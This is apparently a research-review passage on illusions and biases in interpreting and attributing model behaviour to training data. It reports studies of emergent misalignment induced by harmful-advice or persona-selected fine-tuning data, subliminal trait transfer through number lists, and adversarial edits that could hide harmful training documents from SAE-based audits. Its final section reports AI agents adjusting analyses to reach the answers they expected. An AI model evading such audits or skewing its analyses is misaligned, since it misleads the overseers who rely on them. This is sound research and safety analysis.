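It would be wrong to conclude that general-purpose embeddings are good at capturing style. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, compared 40 models on 96 datasets about style, most of which concern the habits of individual authors. Embeddings trained specifically for style usually did better than general ones:

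| Embedding model | Type | Overall score | Clustering | Linguistic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | style | 50.8 | 19.7 | 53.8 |
| STAR | style | 50.8 | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| E5-large-v2 | general | 41.8 | 11.1 | 49.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | general | 40.3 | 8.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | general | 34.7 | 2.7 | 43.0 |

The clustering score is 100 if the clusters match labels such as author or formality exactly, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the embedding to sort texts into five equal bins by linguistic features largely unrelated to topic. Guessing would give 20 percent.

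The style differences in these results and in those of Fan and colleagues vary greatly in size, which would explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. A tweet differs from a bill summary in length, vocabulary and format, whereas two authors who write about the same topic on the same website may differ only in small habits. General embeddings appear to reflect mainly the large differences. They also record some of the small ones, since even Qwen3-Embedding-8B is well above 20 percent in the last column, but these contribute too little to the distances to shape the clusters.

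If an analyst relies on a general embedding, some groups may therefore reflect a source when a theme mattered, and a subtle stylistic cause may not show up as a group at all. A style-specific embedding would be better for finding such a cause, although even STAR's clusters match the labels poorly. Rivera Soto and colleagues also point out that style and content are hard to separate and may overlap.

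Clusters might also follow stylistic differences between human and machine writing. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used 96 versions of one story about a Paris bus journey, 288 excerpts from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and 864 machine rewrites of the bus story in the style of those three writers. It sorted the texts into three clusters with each of 13 embedding models, then compared the clusters with the three sets of texts. The average purity was 0.66, which the paper describes as reasonable.

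This purity score is hard to interpret. Machine rewrites make up 69 percent of the texts, and purity as usually defined can never be lower than the share of the largest class. Twelve of the 13 scores are lower, so the study must have calculated purity in some other way. The clusters may partly recover the origin of the texts, but we can't tell from the score how well. Measures of the human authors' style correlated only weakly with the spread of the embeddings. The highest correlation, 0.21, was for how often names of people, places and organizations occur, which is arguably a measure of content.

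When all the texts answer the same prompt, their topic can't vary much, and shallower properties can account for most of the differences between them. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers to each of 20 prompts and looked for the two directions along which the answers to a prompt varied most, separately in the activations of the model that wrote them and in text embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2. A language model labeled the directions, and the researchers checked whether the labels matched stylistic properties that people had said they would like to control, such as formality. The labels matched for 72.8 percent of the directions from Qwen3.5-4B's activations, but for only 38.4 percent of those from text embeddings. Most of the text-embedding directions seemed to reflect length and shared vocabulary.

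If fine-tuning data was written from a single template, clustering its embeddings may separate little more than long answers from short ones. Using activations instead doesn't guarantee better groups. With activations from DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3 percent of the directions matched, because the structure of the answers varied more than their style.

### Features that respond to a few words

Grouping documents by an active SAE feature avoids measuring distances between whole documents, but the feature itself may respond to something superficial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* first looked for reasoning features in the usual way, by comparing feature activity on step-by-step solutions with activity on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, it kept the 100 features with the largest difference. It then took the words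 that activated each feature most and inserted them into ordinary text.

The 45 to 90 percent of features that responded to inserted words include some with effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Counting only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main experiments is 23 to 66 percent. The study also tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes effects somewhat easier to find. Even so, a large share of these "reasoning" features clearly respond to particular words.

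The study put 248 of the remaining features through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responds to, then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. It found counterexamples for all 248. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This test may be too strict. The model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, which might be enough to find them for most features, including good ones. Running the test on features with an undisputed meaning would show how often good features fail. According to the study, reasoning could also be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

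The study also suggests why SAEs might favor such features. In its simplified model, a text with reasoning produces two kinds of activation. A cue such as the word "wait" always lies along the same direction, while the reasoning spreads over many directions because people can express it in many ways. SAE training penalizes activity, and in this model the penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets any coordinate smaller than that amount to zero.

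For example, suppose the cue has size 1 and the reasoning also has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 directions, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of 0.1. If the penalty shrinks each coordinate by 0.2, the cue keeps a size of 0.8, or 64 percent of its squared size. Only about 5 percent of the reasoning coordinates are larger than 0.2, so the reasoning keeps only about 1 percent of its squared size. Real SAE training is more complicated, and the study offers the model only as motivation for its experiments.

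Suppose an analyst finds that documents labeled "step-by-step reasoning" strongly influence a model's habit of rambling. The group might just be documents that contain "wait" and "let me think". To test this, the analyst could paraphrase a sample of them without these phrases and see whether the feature that defines the group is still active. This requires no retraining, but it shows only whether the grouping depends on those phrases, not what made the model ramble.

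### Villains, sarcasm and emergent misalignment

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of web text lies behind emergent misalignment, and trained models on the documents that their features had picked out. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned comparison models on good advice in the same fields. A judge model then rated 240 answers from each model, 30 for each of eight open-ended questions, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. The models trained on harmful advice gave 17 to 35 percent misaligned answers, and the comparison models at most 0.4 percent.

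To find the features involved, Vetter and colleagues measured how active each SAE feature was in the misaligned and comparison models on the same 44 prompts. For each field, they took the 200 features whose activity had increased most, then kept those with labels that suggested harmful characters, manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its rules). This left about 30 features per model, 126 in total.

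Next, they steered the comparison models with each of the 126 features, and 25 of them (20 percent) induced misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 27B feature labeled as a harmful jailbreak persona, made 62 percent of answers misaligned. The weakest feature they counted as a success made 4.4 percent misaligned.

The 20 percent success rate is far better than chance. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of 200. At the best steering strength, the random features produced on average 0.06 to 0.20 percent misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the features chosen by label. Promising features got some extra trials at intermediate strengths, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Automatic labels can therefore help in deciding what to test, even when most of the chosen features fail. By contrast,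 the amount a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict whether steering with it would work.

Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents from Dolma 3, the open pretraining collection of OLMo 3, for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of these features. The collection is a stand-in for the four models' training data, which isn't public. Some features picked out recognizable themes, such as fictional villains or abusive control. Features for sarcasm and jailbreaks picked out texts that shared a tone or a way of arguing but covered many subjects. For some of these features, no subject made up more than 10 percent of the top documents. Some advertisements for adult content also ranked high because of their urgent calls to action.

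Vetter and colleagues built training sets for three of the features to test whether such documents can cause misalignment. For each feature, they took the 50,000 documents that activated it most, filtered them for quality and harmful content, and had a language model write a user prompt that each document could answer. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. GPT-4o-mini then produced two versions of the data. In one, it cleaned up the human-written text while preserving its content and tone, and in the other, it wrote a new prompt and answer based on each pair. A further control used synthetic pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written from random documents.

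The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 training examples. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers and the second is the percentage of incoherent ones. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the model.

| Training data | Low learning rate ($10^{-5}$) | High learning rate ($10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.50 / 20.00 | 4.58 / 32.08 |
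| Synthetic pairs from the same documents | 2.08 / 4.58 | 10.42 / 9.58 |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 0.83 / 8.33 | 3.96 / 8.75 |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that a harmful theme alone is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. Training on human-written documents with that theme mostly made the model incoherent, while training on synthetic pairs with the same theme produced coherent misaligned answers. An analyst who relied only on the labels might have reported that stories about villains cause emergent misalignment, even though training on the stories did not reliably produce it.

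The difference is less clear than it first appears. At the low learning rate, the human-written documents produced about as many misaligned answers as the synthetic pairs. At the high rate, incoherent answers hide part of the effect because they can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 6.7 percent were misaligned for the human-written documents and 11.5 percent for the synthetic pairs.

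It is also unclear which property of the synthetic pairs mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest either the format of a prompt and a direct response, or phrasing typical of a language model. The content may have changed too, since GPT-4o-mini could make a harmful idea more explicit than the original document did. Having people write direct answers on the same themes would help separate these possibilities.

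The theme still mattered. Synthetic pairs from random documents had the same format and writer, but training on them at the high learning rate produced 3.96 percent misaligned answers, compared with 10.42 percent for pairs from the selected documents. Across two Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The true uncertainty is larger, because each result comes from a single training run and the answers cover only eight questions.

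Vetter and colleagues say the selected content contributed the larger share of the misalignment. This is true of Gemma 3, where the selected content added 6.5 of the 10.4 percentage points. But in Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, synthetic pairs from random documents produced 3.75 percent misalignment, and the selected content raised this only to 6.25 percent.

The comparison also can't show that the SAE features were needed to find these documents. Vetter and colleagues filtered the selected documents for harmful content, but apparently not the random ones, so a simple search for harmful text might have worked just as well. Even in Gemma 2, pairs based on Gemma 3's feature worked better, producing up to 10.8 percent misaligned answers, compared with 7.1 percent for pairs based on Gemma 2's own feature. This suggests that the documents' content mattered more than which model's feature had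 selected them.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, the training documents have no visible connection to the behavior. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) had one model, the teacher, generate training data for another, the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". The data never mentions cats, but a student trained only on these numbers sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. Scientific American describes a similar experiment with a teacher that liked owls, and notes that filtering out undesirable answers may not stop a student from picking up a teacher's traits.

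No method that groups documents by meaning can explain how a model acquires a preference from data that never mentions it. Suppose a model learns to prefer cats from a fine-tuning set of number lists, some written by a teacher model that prefers cats and the rest by a teacher with no favorite animal. Clustering the lists by their embeddings would probably put them all in one group, which a language model would correctly label "number sequences". The preference comes from the first teacher's lists, not from number sequences in general, but removing the whole group and retraining would eliminate it and so seem to confirm the label as the explanation. A document's origin counts as surface style under the definition used here, but a reader couldn't detect it in the text, so an analyst would need records of where each document came from.

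Researchers don't yet know how widely subliminal learning occurs. They have found it in several OpenAI models and in small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenges the idea that the effect is a general property of training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If the effect depends on LoRA, it may matter less when developers train all of a model's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

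A preliminary experiment suggests that number lists can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated them. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists with random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how much training on each number would push the model toward naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favorite. Then they trained a new model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss, so the model did not learn to predict them. By choosing which numbers to leave out, they could change the model's favorite animal.

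Here the individual influence estimates showed something that no theme could have. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with a different random seed or data order. So even a complete list of the "elephant numbers" for one run might not explain the next.

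## Interpretability illusions

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right on the evidence inspected but fails on other data or under intervention. The evidence is read correctly and does agree with the explanation, but this kind of evidence would have agreed even if the explanation were false. Collecting more of the same kind therefore cannot expose the error.

An interpretability illusion persists when someone checks the work and repeats the test on new documents, so exposing it takes a different kind of test. Checking the work usually exposes plain errors, such as a bug or a misread excerpt, and repeating the test usually exposes chance findings, such as the highest score among 131,072 features. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes an illusion in which a method for inferring properties scored well even when its input features were random or corrupted.

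### One neuron with several meanings

The term became familiar through Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and, for several neurons, read the ten sentences in each collection that activated the neuron most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what a song meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have been confident that the neuron detects questions about songs.

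Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the random samples. But they also found one in 82 percent of the top-ten sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

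This happens because similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same part of a region, so they often share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since one reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

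How strongly a pattern suggests that a neuron encodes a single concept depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a neuron encodes a single concept, and that such a neuron would always show a pattern. Finding a pattern raises that probability to about 64 percent if the baseline is random sentences, which show a pattern 14 percent of the time, but only to about 23 percent if the baseline is random directions.

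Some directions in BERT did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. It was true in all four for 1.9 percent, far more than chance would produce.

The study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, so its results do not show that all neurons are this unreliable. The more recent work by Arora and colleagues concerns units inside a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token separately.

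The same illusion could easily arise in data attribution, although this is an inference from the BERT result. Suppose a feature's strongest examples in web text are legal disclaimers, so the analyst labels it "legal disclaimers". In a chat dataset with few disclaimers, the feature is mostly active on refusals. If the feature's group strongly influences how often the model refuses, the analyst will report that legal text made the model refuse, when the cause was the refusals in the chat data. Testing the label on more web text would only confirm it. Relabeling the feature from the chat data would help, but the top chat documents for a random direction might also share a topic, so the analyst should label some random directions for comparison.

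### Changing behavior through an unused path

Intervening on a model seems safer than reading examples, but it can produce illusions too. In activation patching, researchers run a model on input A, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model runs on input B. If the output changes to what A would have produced, they conclude that the replaced activations carry the relevant information. A finer version replaces only the part along one direction $v$ of length 1:

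$$a_B' = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For input $x$, the units have activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies $x$ through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

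Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit, changes the activations from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch passes this difference to the dormant unit, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the model correctly predicts Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced this ability to attention heads that signal the position of the repeated name and later heads that read the signal. An MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seems to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an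 optimization method, to find the direction in this MLP that best reversed the signal when patched, and did the same in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent, the model has no preference on average, and above 100 percent it prefers the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
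| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, so the search method can also find directions the model actually uses.

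Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a normal result of how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test can reject a good explanation. In the three-unit network, patching along the third unit alone is plainly faithful and gives an output of 5, but removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8.

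Wu and colleagues get that number because they remove part of the direction, which shortens it, and don't rescale it. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated this way, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. The example therefore supports the reply's broader point, though not for the reason given. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles.

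The reply by Wu and colleagues makes a stronger objection about the measurements. The MLP patch reduced the preference by 46.7 percent but changed only 4.2 percent of the model's answers, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, and that three effects of this size would together change the answer. Both points are reasonable. Patching the MLP direction gives only weak control over the model, but the contrast with the residual stream still suggests that the effect comes from an unusual path.

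*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This may be harmless or may activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell which. Part of the difficulty, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, is that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated maps to match a network to an algorithm, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm, so a successful match gives no information.

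Data attribution could fail in a similar way if a direction steered the model well but training never used it. No study cited here demonstrates this, but it could happen in the three-unit network. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the weight on the third unit, so that the output rises from $x$ to $2x$, and changes nothing else. An analyst then examines the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. A training document with $x = 4$ scores about 2.8 on it because of the disconnected unit, and steering by one unit along it raises the output by about 1.4 because of the dormant unit. Training documents therefore activate the direction, and steering along it produces the behavior, even though fine-tuning worked through neither of these units.

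The high-scoring documents might still be the right ones, because the first and third units always agree in this network. In a larger model the units could disagree, and the ranking would then favor the wrong documents. One partial safeguard is to steer only with features that became more active during fine-tuning, as Vetter and colleagues did in their study of emergent misalignment.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

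An intervention can have a positive average effect and still do nothing, or the opposite, on many inputs, so readers may mistakenly take the average to describe all of them. A LessWrong post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes this as an illusion its author had encountered twice. In one case, an SAE feature seemed important for a task using sentences that name Mary and John, but its activations showed that it was involved in only one of the two possible orders of the names.

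Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. They steered two chat models at seven strengths and measured how quickly the preference for the target answer rose with strength. In several sets, steering lowered that preference on almost half of the questions.

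Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. On some question sets, the models were easier to steer when the target answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they computed the steering directions, but the bias remained.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompt formats in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Every format had a positive average effect but often moved individual samples the wrong way. Braun's thesis on the same question, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to compute the direction were more consistent with one another, which suggests that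 some of these directions average over several different things.

Groups of training documents can hide the same kind of split. Take an invented group of 1,000 documents labeled "flattery", where a positive influence score means that a document makes the model more flattering:

| Documents | Number | Influence of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that praise weak essays | 300 | +10 | +3,000 |
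| Advice on how to recognize flattery | 700 | −3 | −2,100 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | +0.9 on average | +900 |

The label fits every document, and the group as a whole makes the model more flattering, but 70 percent of its documents make the model less flattering. If the influence scores add up, removing the whole group reduces flattery, while removing only the advice increases it. A developer who read the result as "documents about flattery cause flattery" might delete more such advice and make the model more flattering.

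The standard deviation of the scores is about 6, so the average of 0.9 is nearly five standard errors above zero, too far to be due to chance. The result would probably hold in a random half of the documents. The split would not show up in the summed scores that Kowal and colleagues use to rank SAE features, or in the sums that Matlin and colleagues compute for topics.

Reporting the share of members with negative scores would reveal it, although noisy estimates can make some documents look negative when they are not. The LessWrong post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. It also warns against trying one subdivision after another until the variance looks small, because that would itself be post hoc selection.

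### Small edits and different features

An SAE's description of a text can also change when the text barely changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token at a time in short texts and compared the active features before and after. They chose the new tokens to change these features as much as possible, using a search method first developed to make chatbots give harmful answers.

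One such change reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20 to 30 percent. A change could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. Li and colleagues succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts to switch off particular features.

To check whether the model still represented the texts the same way, the researchers trained probes on its activations to detect properties such as harmfulness or positive sentiment. The edits raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's short summaries of the texts also rarely mentioned the inserted tokens. These results are good evidence that the edits preserved the broad topic, but they don't directly measure how the model's answers changed. A single word can also change what a sentence means, so some of the new features may have been correct.

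Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word with a synonym, which is closer to ordinary variation. This reduced the overlap to between 66 and 73 percent but never switched off any of the features they had selected as most active on the original text. The features that changed were therefore probably weaker, so a description based on the few strongest features may be fairly stable.

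In attribution, a document's weak membership in a group therefore probably means little. If an analyst counts a document as a member whenever a feature is active at all, replacing a word with a synonym could move the document into or out of many groups without changing what the model learns from it. This too is an inference. Li and colleagues recorded features only at the end of a short added prompt, whereas attribution usually looks at every token in a document, which may make membership more stable. Analysts could test this by paraphrasing a sample of the training documents and forming the groups again.

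Deliberate edits would be a more serious problem. Someone who wanted to hide harmful training documents might add tokens that switch off the feature an analyst uses to find them. The analyst could then report that the harmful theme was absent from the data, even though the model learned from those documents.

### An illusion or a local truth

A label might describe a feature perfectly on a chatbot's conversations with its users but fail on novels and legal documents. It is not obvious that this should count as an illusion. If nobody uses the chatbot for those texts, its developer could reasonably call the label accurate for the chatbot's actual use. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly notes that any method that computes an explanation from a chosen dataset depends on that dataset. The term "illusion" would be useless if it covered every such explanation.

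Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global, dataset-level and local concepts. A global concept becomes more common along a direction everywhere in the activation space. A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it increases. Dataset-level concepts are real, so a limited claim such as "on Quora questions, this neuron tracks questions about songs" could be right. But it needs more support than the ten sentences that activate the neuron most, because a local cluster at the edge of the dataset would produce the same ten.

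An explanation based on one dataset can be true of that dataset even if it fails on another. It becomes an illusion when someone applies it to the model in general or to a dataset that nobody has checked it on.

The answer is fairly clear in the chatbot case, because a label used for data attribution has to be true of the training documents. A label that is true only of users' conversations is an illusion for this purpose, even if it works well for monitoring. If it fits only the training documents, it is a local truth, which is adequate for describing the group.

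A description that is accurate on the current data may still be a poor guide to what would happen if the data changed. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers by clustering their internal representations or reducing the number of dimensions. The simplified versions imitated the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests that required systematic generalization, such as unfamiliar structures of nested brackets. Sometimes the original generalized and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. If a developer removes some documents and trains again, a label that fits the current data cannot guarantee how the new model will behave.

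## Confirmation bias in naming and accepting concepts

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear evidence as support. Suppose an analyst suspects that flattering answers in the training data made a model flatter its users. If the top group of documents is labeled "praise and encouragement", the analyst will probably accept the label at a glance, but will probably go back and check the documents if it is labeled "weather reports".

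Confirmation bias is a separate problem from post hoc selection. Selection can be circular even when a program does it and no one's expectations are involved. A researcher can also misread the documents in a group after fixing the group, the test and the threshold in advance, and statistical corrections for the number of features searched do not correct that misreading.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, they heard whether it fit the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear yes both times without getting any closer to the real rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it doesn't fit the guess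 but still gets a yes.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which only six people named the right rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually did. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fit it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Wason's participants tended to guess a rule that was too narrow, and any triple that fits such a guess gets a yes. A labeler who sees only texts on which a feature is active has a similar problem, but tends to miss that a label is too broad. Such a label fits every active text, so active texts can't show that it is wrong. In the earlier example, the wine reviews all fit the label "food and drink", but a recipe on which the feature is inactive would contradict it.

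Testing cases that fit one's guess can still be useful because, as Jhaveri and colleagues note, it can refute a guess that is broader than the truth. Someone who writes new texts about food and checks whether the feature is active on them will soon find out that "food and drink" is too broad. But this test will miss a label that is too narrow, so a full check also needs texts that activate the feature and that the labeler hasn't seen.

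Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to language models, with up to 45 tests per rule. Without special instructions, the models found between 6 and 73 percent of the rules, and those that proposed more contradicting tests generally did better. But Qwen3-32B found more rules when it reasoned before answering (41 percent instead of 33), even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

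Two instructions borrowed from studies of people reduced the bias. One was to propose a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. The other was to give two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. For models that reason before answering, the instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. For models that don't, asking for two rules lowered it from about 19 to 13 percent, so this approach won't help every explainer.

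### What people see in a group

Topic models sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes, and people who study them have long known that readers can find a name for almost any list of words. Chang and colleagues (2009) therefore tested readers instead of asking for their opinion. In their word intrusion task, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes it, readers saw a topic's five most frequent words plus one word that was rare in that topic but common in another, and had to pick the odd one out. "Oven" is easy to spot in "judge, court, trial, lawyer, verdict, oven". If the topic has no real theme, readers can only guess and will be right about one time in six.

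*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) contrasts this behavioral test, in which people pick out an intruding word, with the usual alternative of having them rate a topic on a three-point scale. A generous reader can rate every topic highly, but generosity doesn't help in finding the intruder. In Chang and colleagues' study, the models that fit the text better statistically produced less coherent topics.

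The same test would work with documents. An analyst could show readers five documents from a group and one from outside it. If readers can pick out the outside document, the other five have something in common, though it could be their format. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tried word intrusion on specialist collections, so it is unclear how well readers would do with, say, a fine-tuning set of medical advice.

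In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people's descriptions of groups of photos were true. They trained an image model to detect objects such as airplanes and broccoli. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to look for groups of similar photos on which the model often failed, and used random samples of its errors as a baseline. Fifteen students with machine learning experience each saw 12 groups, without knowing where they came from, and described the kind of photo on which the model fails.

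Johnson and colleagues then looked for photos that matched each of the 180 descriptions and found enough to test 136 of them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on its photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the group | Photos that fit the description (of 20) | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
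| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

The algorithms seem to have helped, although the difference in correctness between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. But descriptions that fit the photos well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fit at least 15 of an algorithm's 20 photos, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a theme and leave out similar photos on which the model succeeds.

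Confirmation bias could easily affect how someone names a concept from the 20 most influential documents for a behavior. If 13 of them are about cooking, cooking looks like the cause, even if thousands of other cooking documents in the dataset have no influence. A property that is common throughout the dataset can also mislead. If 60 percent of the dataset is in a formal tone, about 12 of 20 documents chosen at random will be formal, so finding 12 formal documents among the most influential 20 is not evidence that tone caused the behavior.

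Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read top-ranked documents may miss patterns or disagree with one another, and cite studies of vision models by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues. In Johnson and colleagues' study, three people described each group. All three agreed on only 25 percent of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30 percent. One person's reading is therefore weak evidence, though reading examples has some value. Borowski and colleagues found that natural images explain a vision network's activity better than synthetic images made for the purpose.

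Expert approval may not be much better. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a language model changed while it trained on the strategy game Diplomacy. Its hypotheses, such as that the model increasingly talked like Napoleon, came from SAE features, groups of similar features and language-model summaries of the games. Three experts rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their sources. Separately, judge models tried to tell early excerpts from late ones, with and without a hypothesis.

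The experts rated the summary-based hypotheses highest, calling them helpful 90 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of these hypotheses significantly improved the judges' accuracy. They rated hypotheses based on groups of features helpful 85 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the hypotheses of this type significantly improved accuracy. The summaries may be more useful than these results suggest, because the excerpts had only 250 tokens, which put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. Still, the experts' ratings poorly predicted which hypotheses would help on this task.

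### Language models with expectations

An explainer model might also write a biased label if its prompt describes the behavior the analyst wants to explain. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but it is plausible because *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a library of explanation tools, warns that labels written by language models depend heavily on the prompt. The closest experiments are on AI agents that analyze data.

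Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents the same synthetic medical records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Only the name of the exposure varied: alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "exposure X". The records contained a real harmful effect. An agent could shrink it by adjusting for medical visits and medication, which is a mistake because these came after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 made this adjustment in its final answer in 6 percent of the alcohol runs and 66 percent of the vaccine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never did so in either set of runs.

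To rule out the possibility that agents believed the adjustment suits vaccine data better, Yang built records with no real effect, in which the same adjustment produced a false effect. Two of the agents now used it in 12 and 20 percent of their final answers about alcohol and never in those about the vaccine. They seem to have favored the adjustment when it led to the answer they expected.

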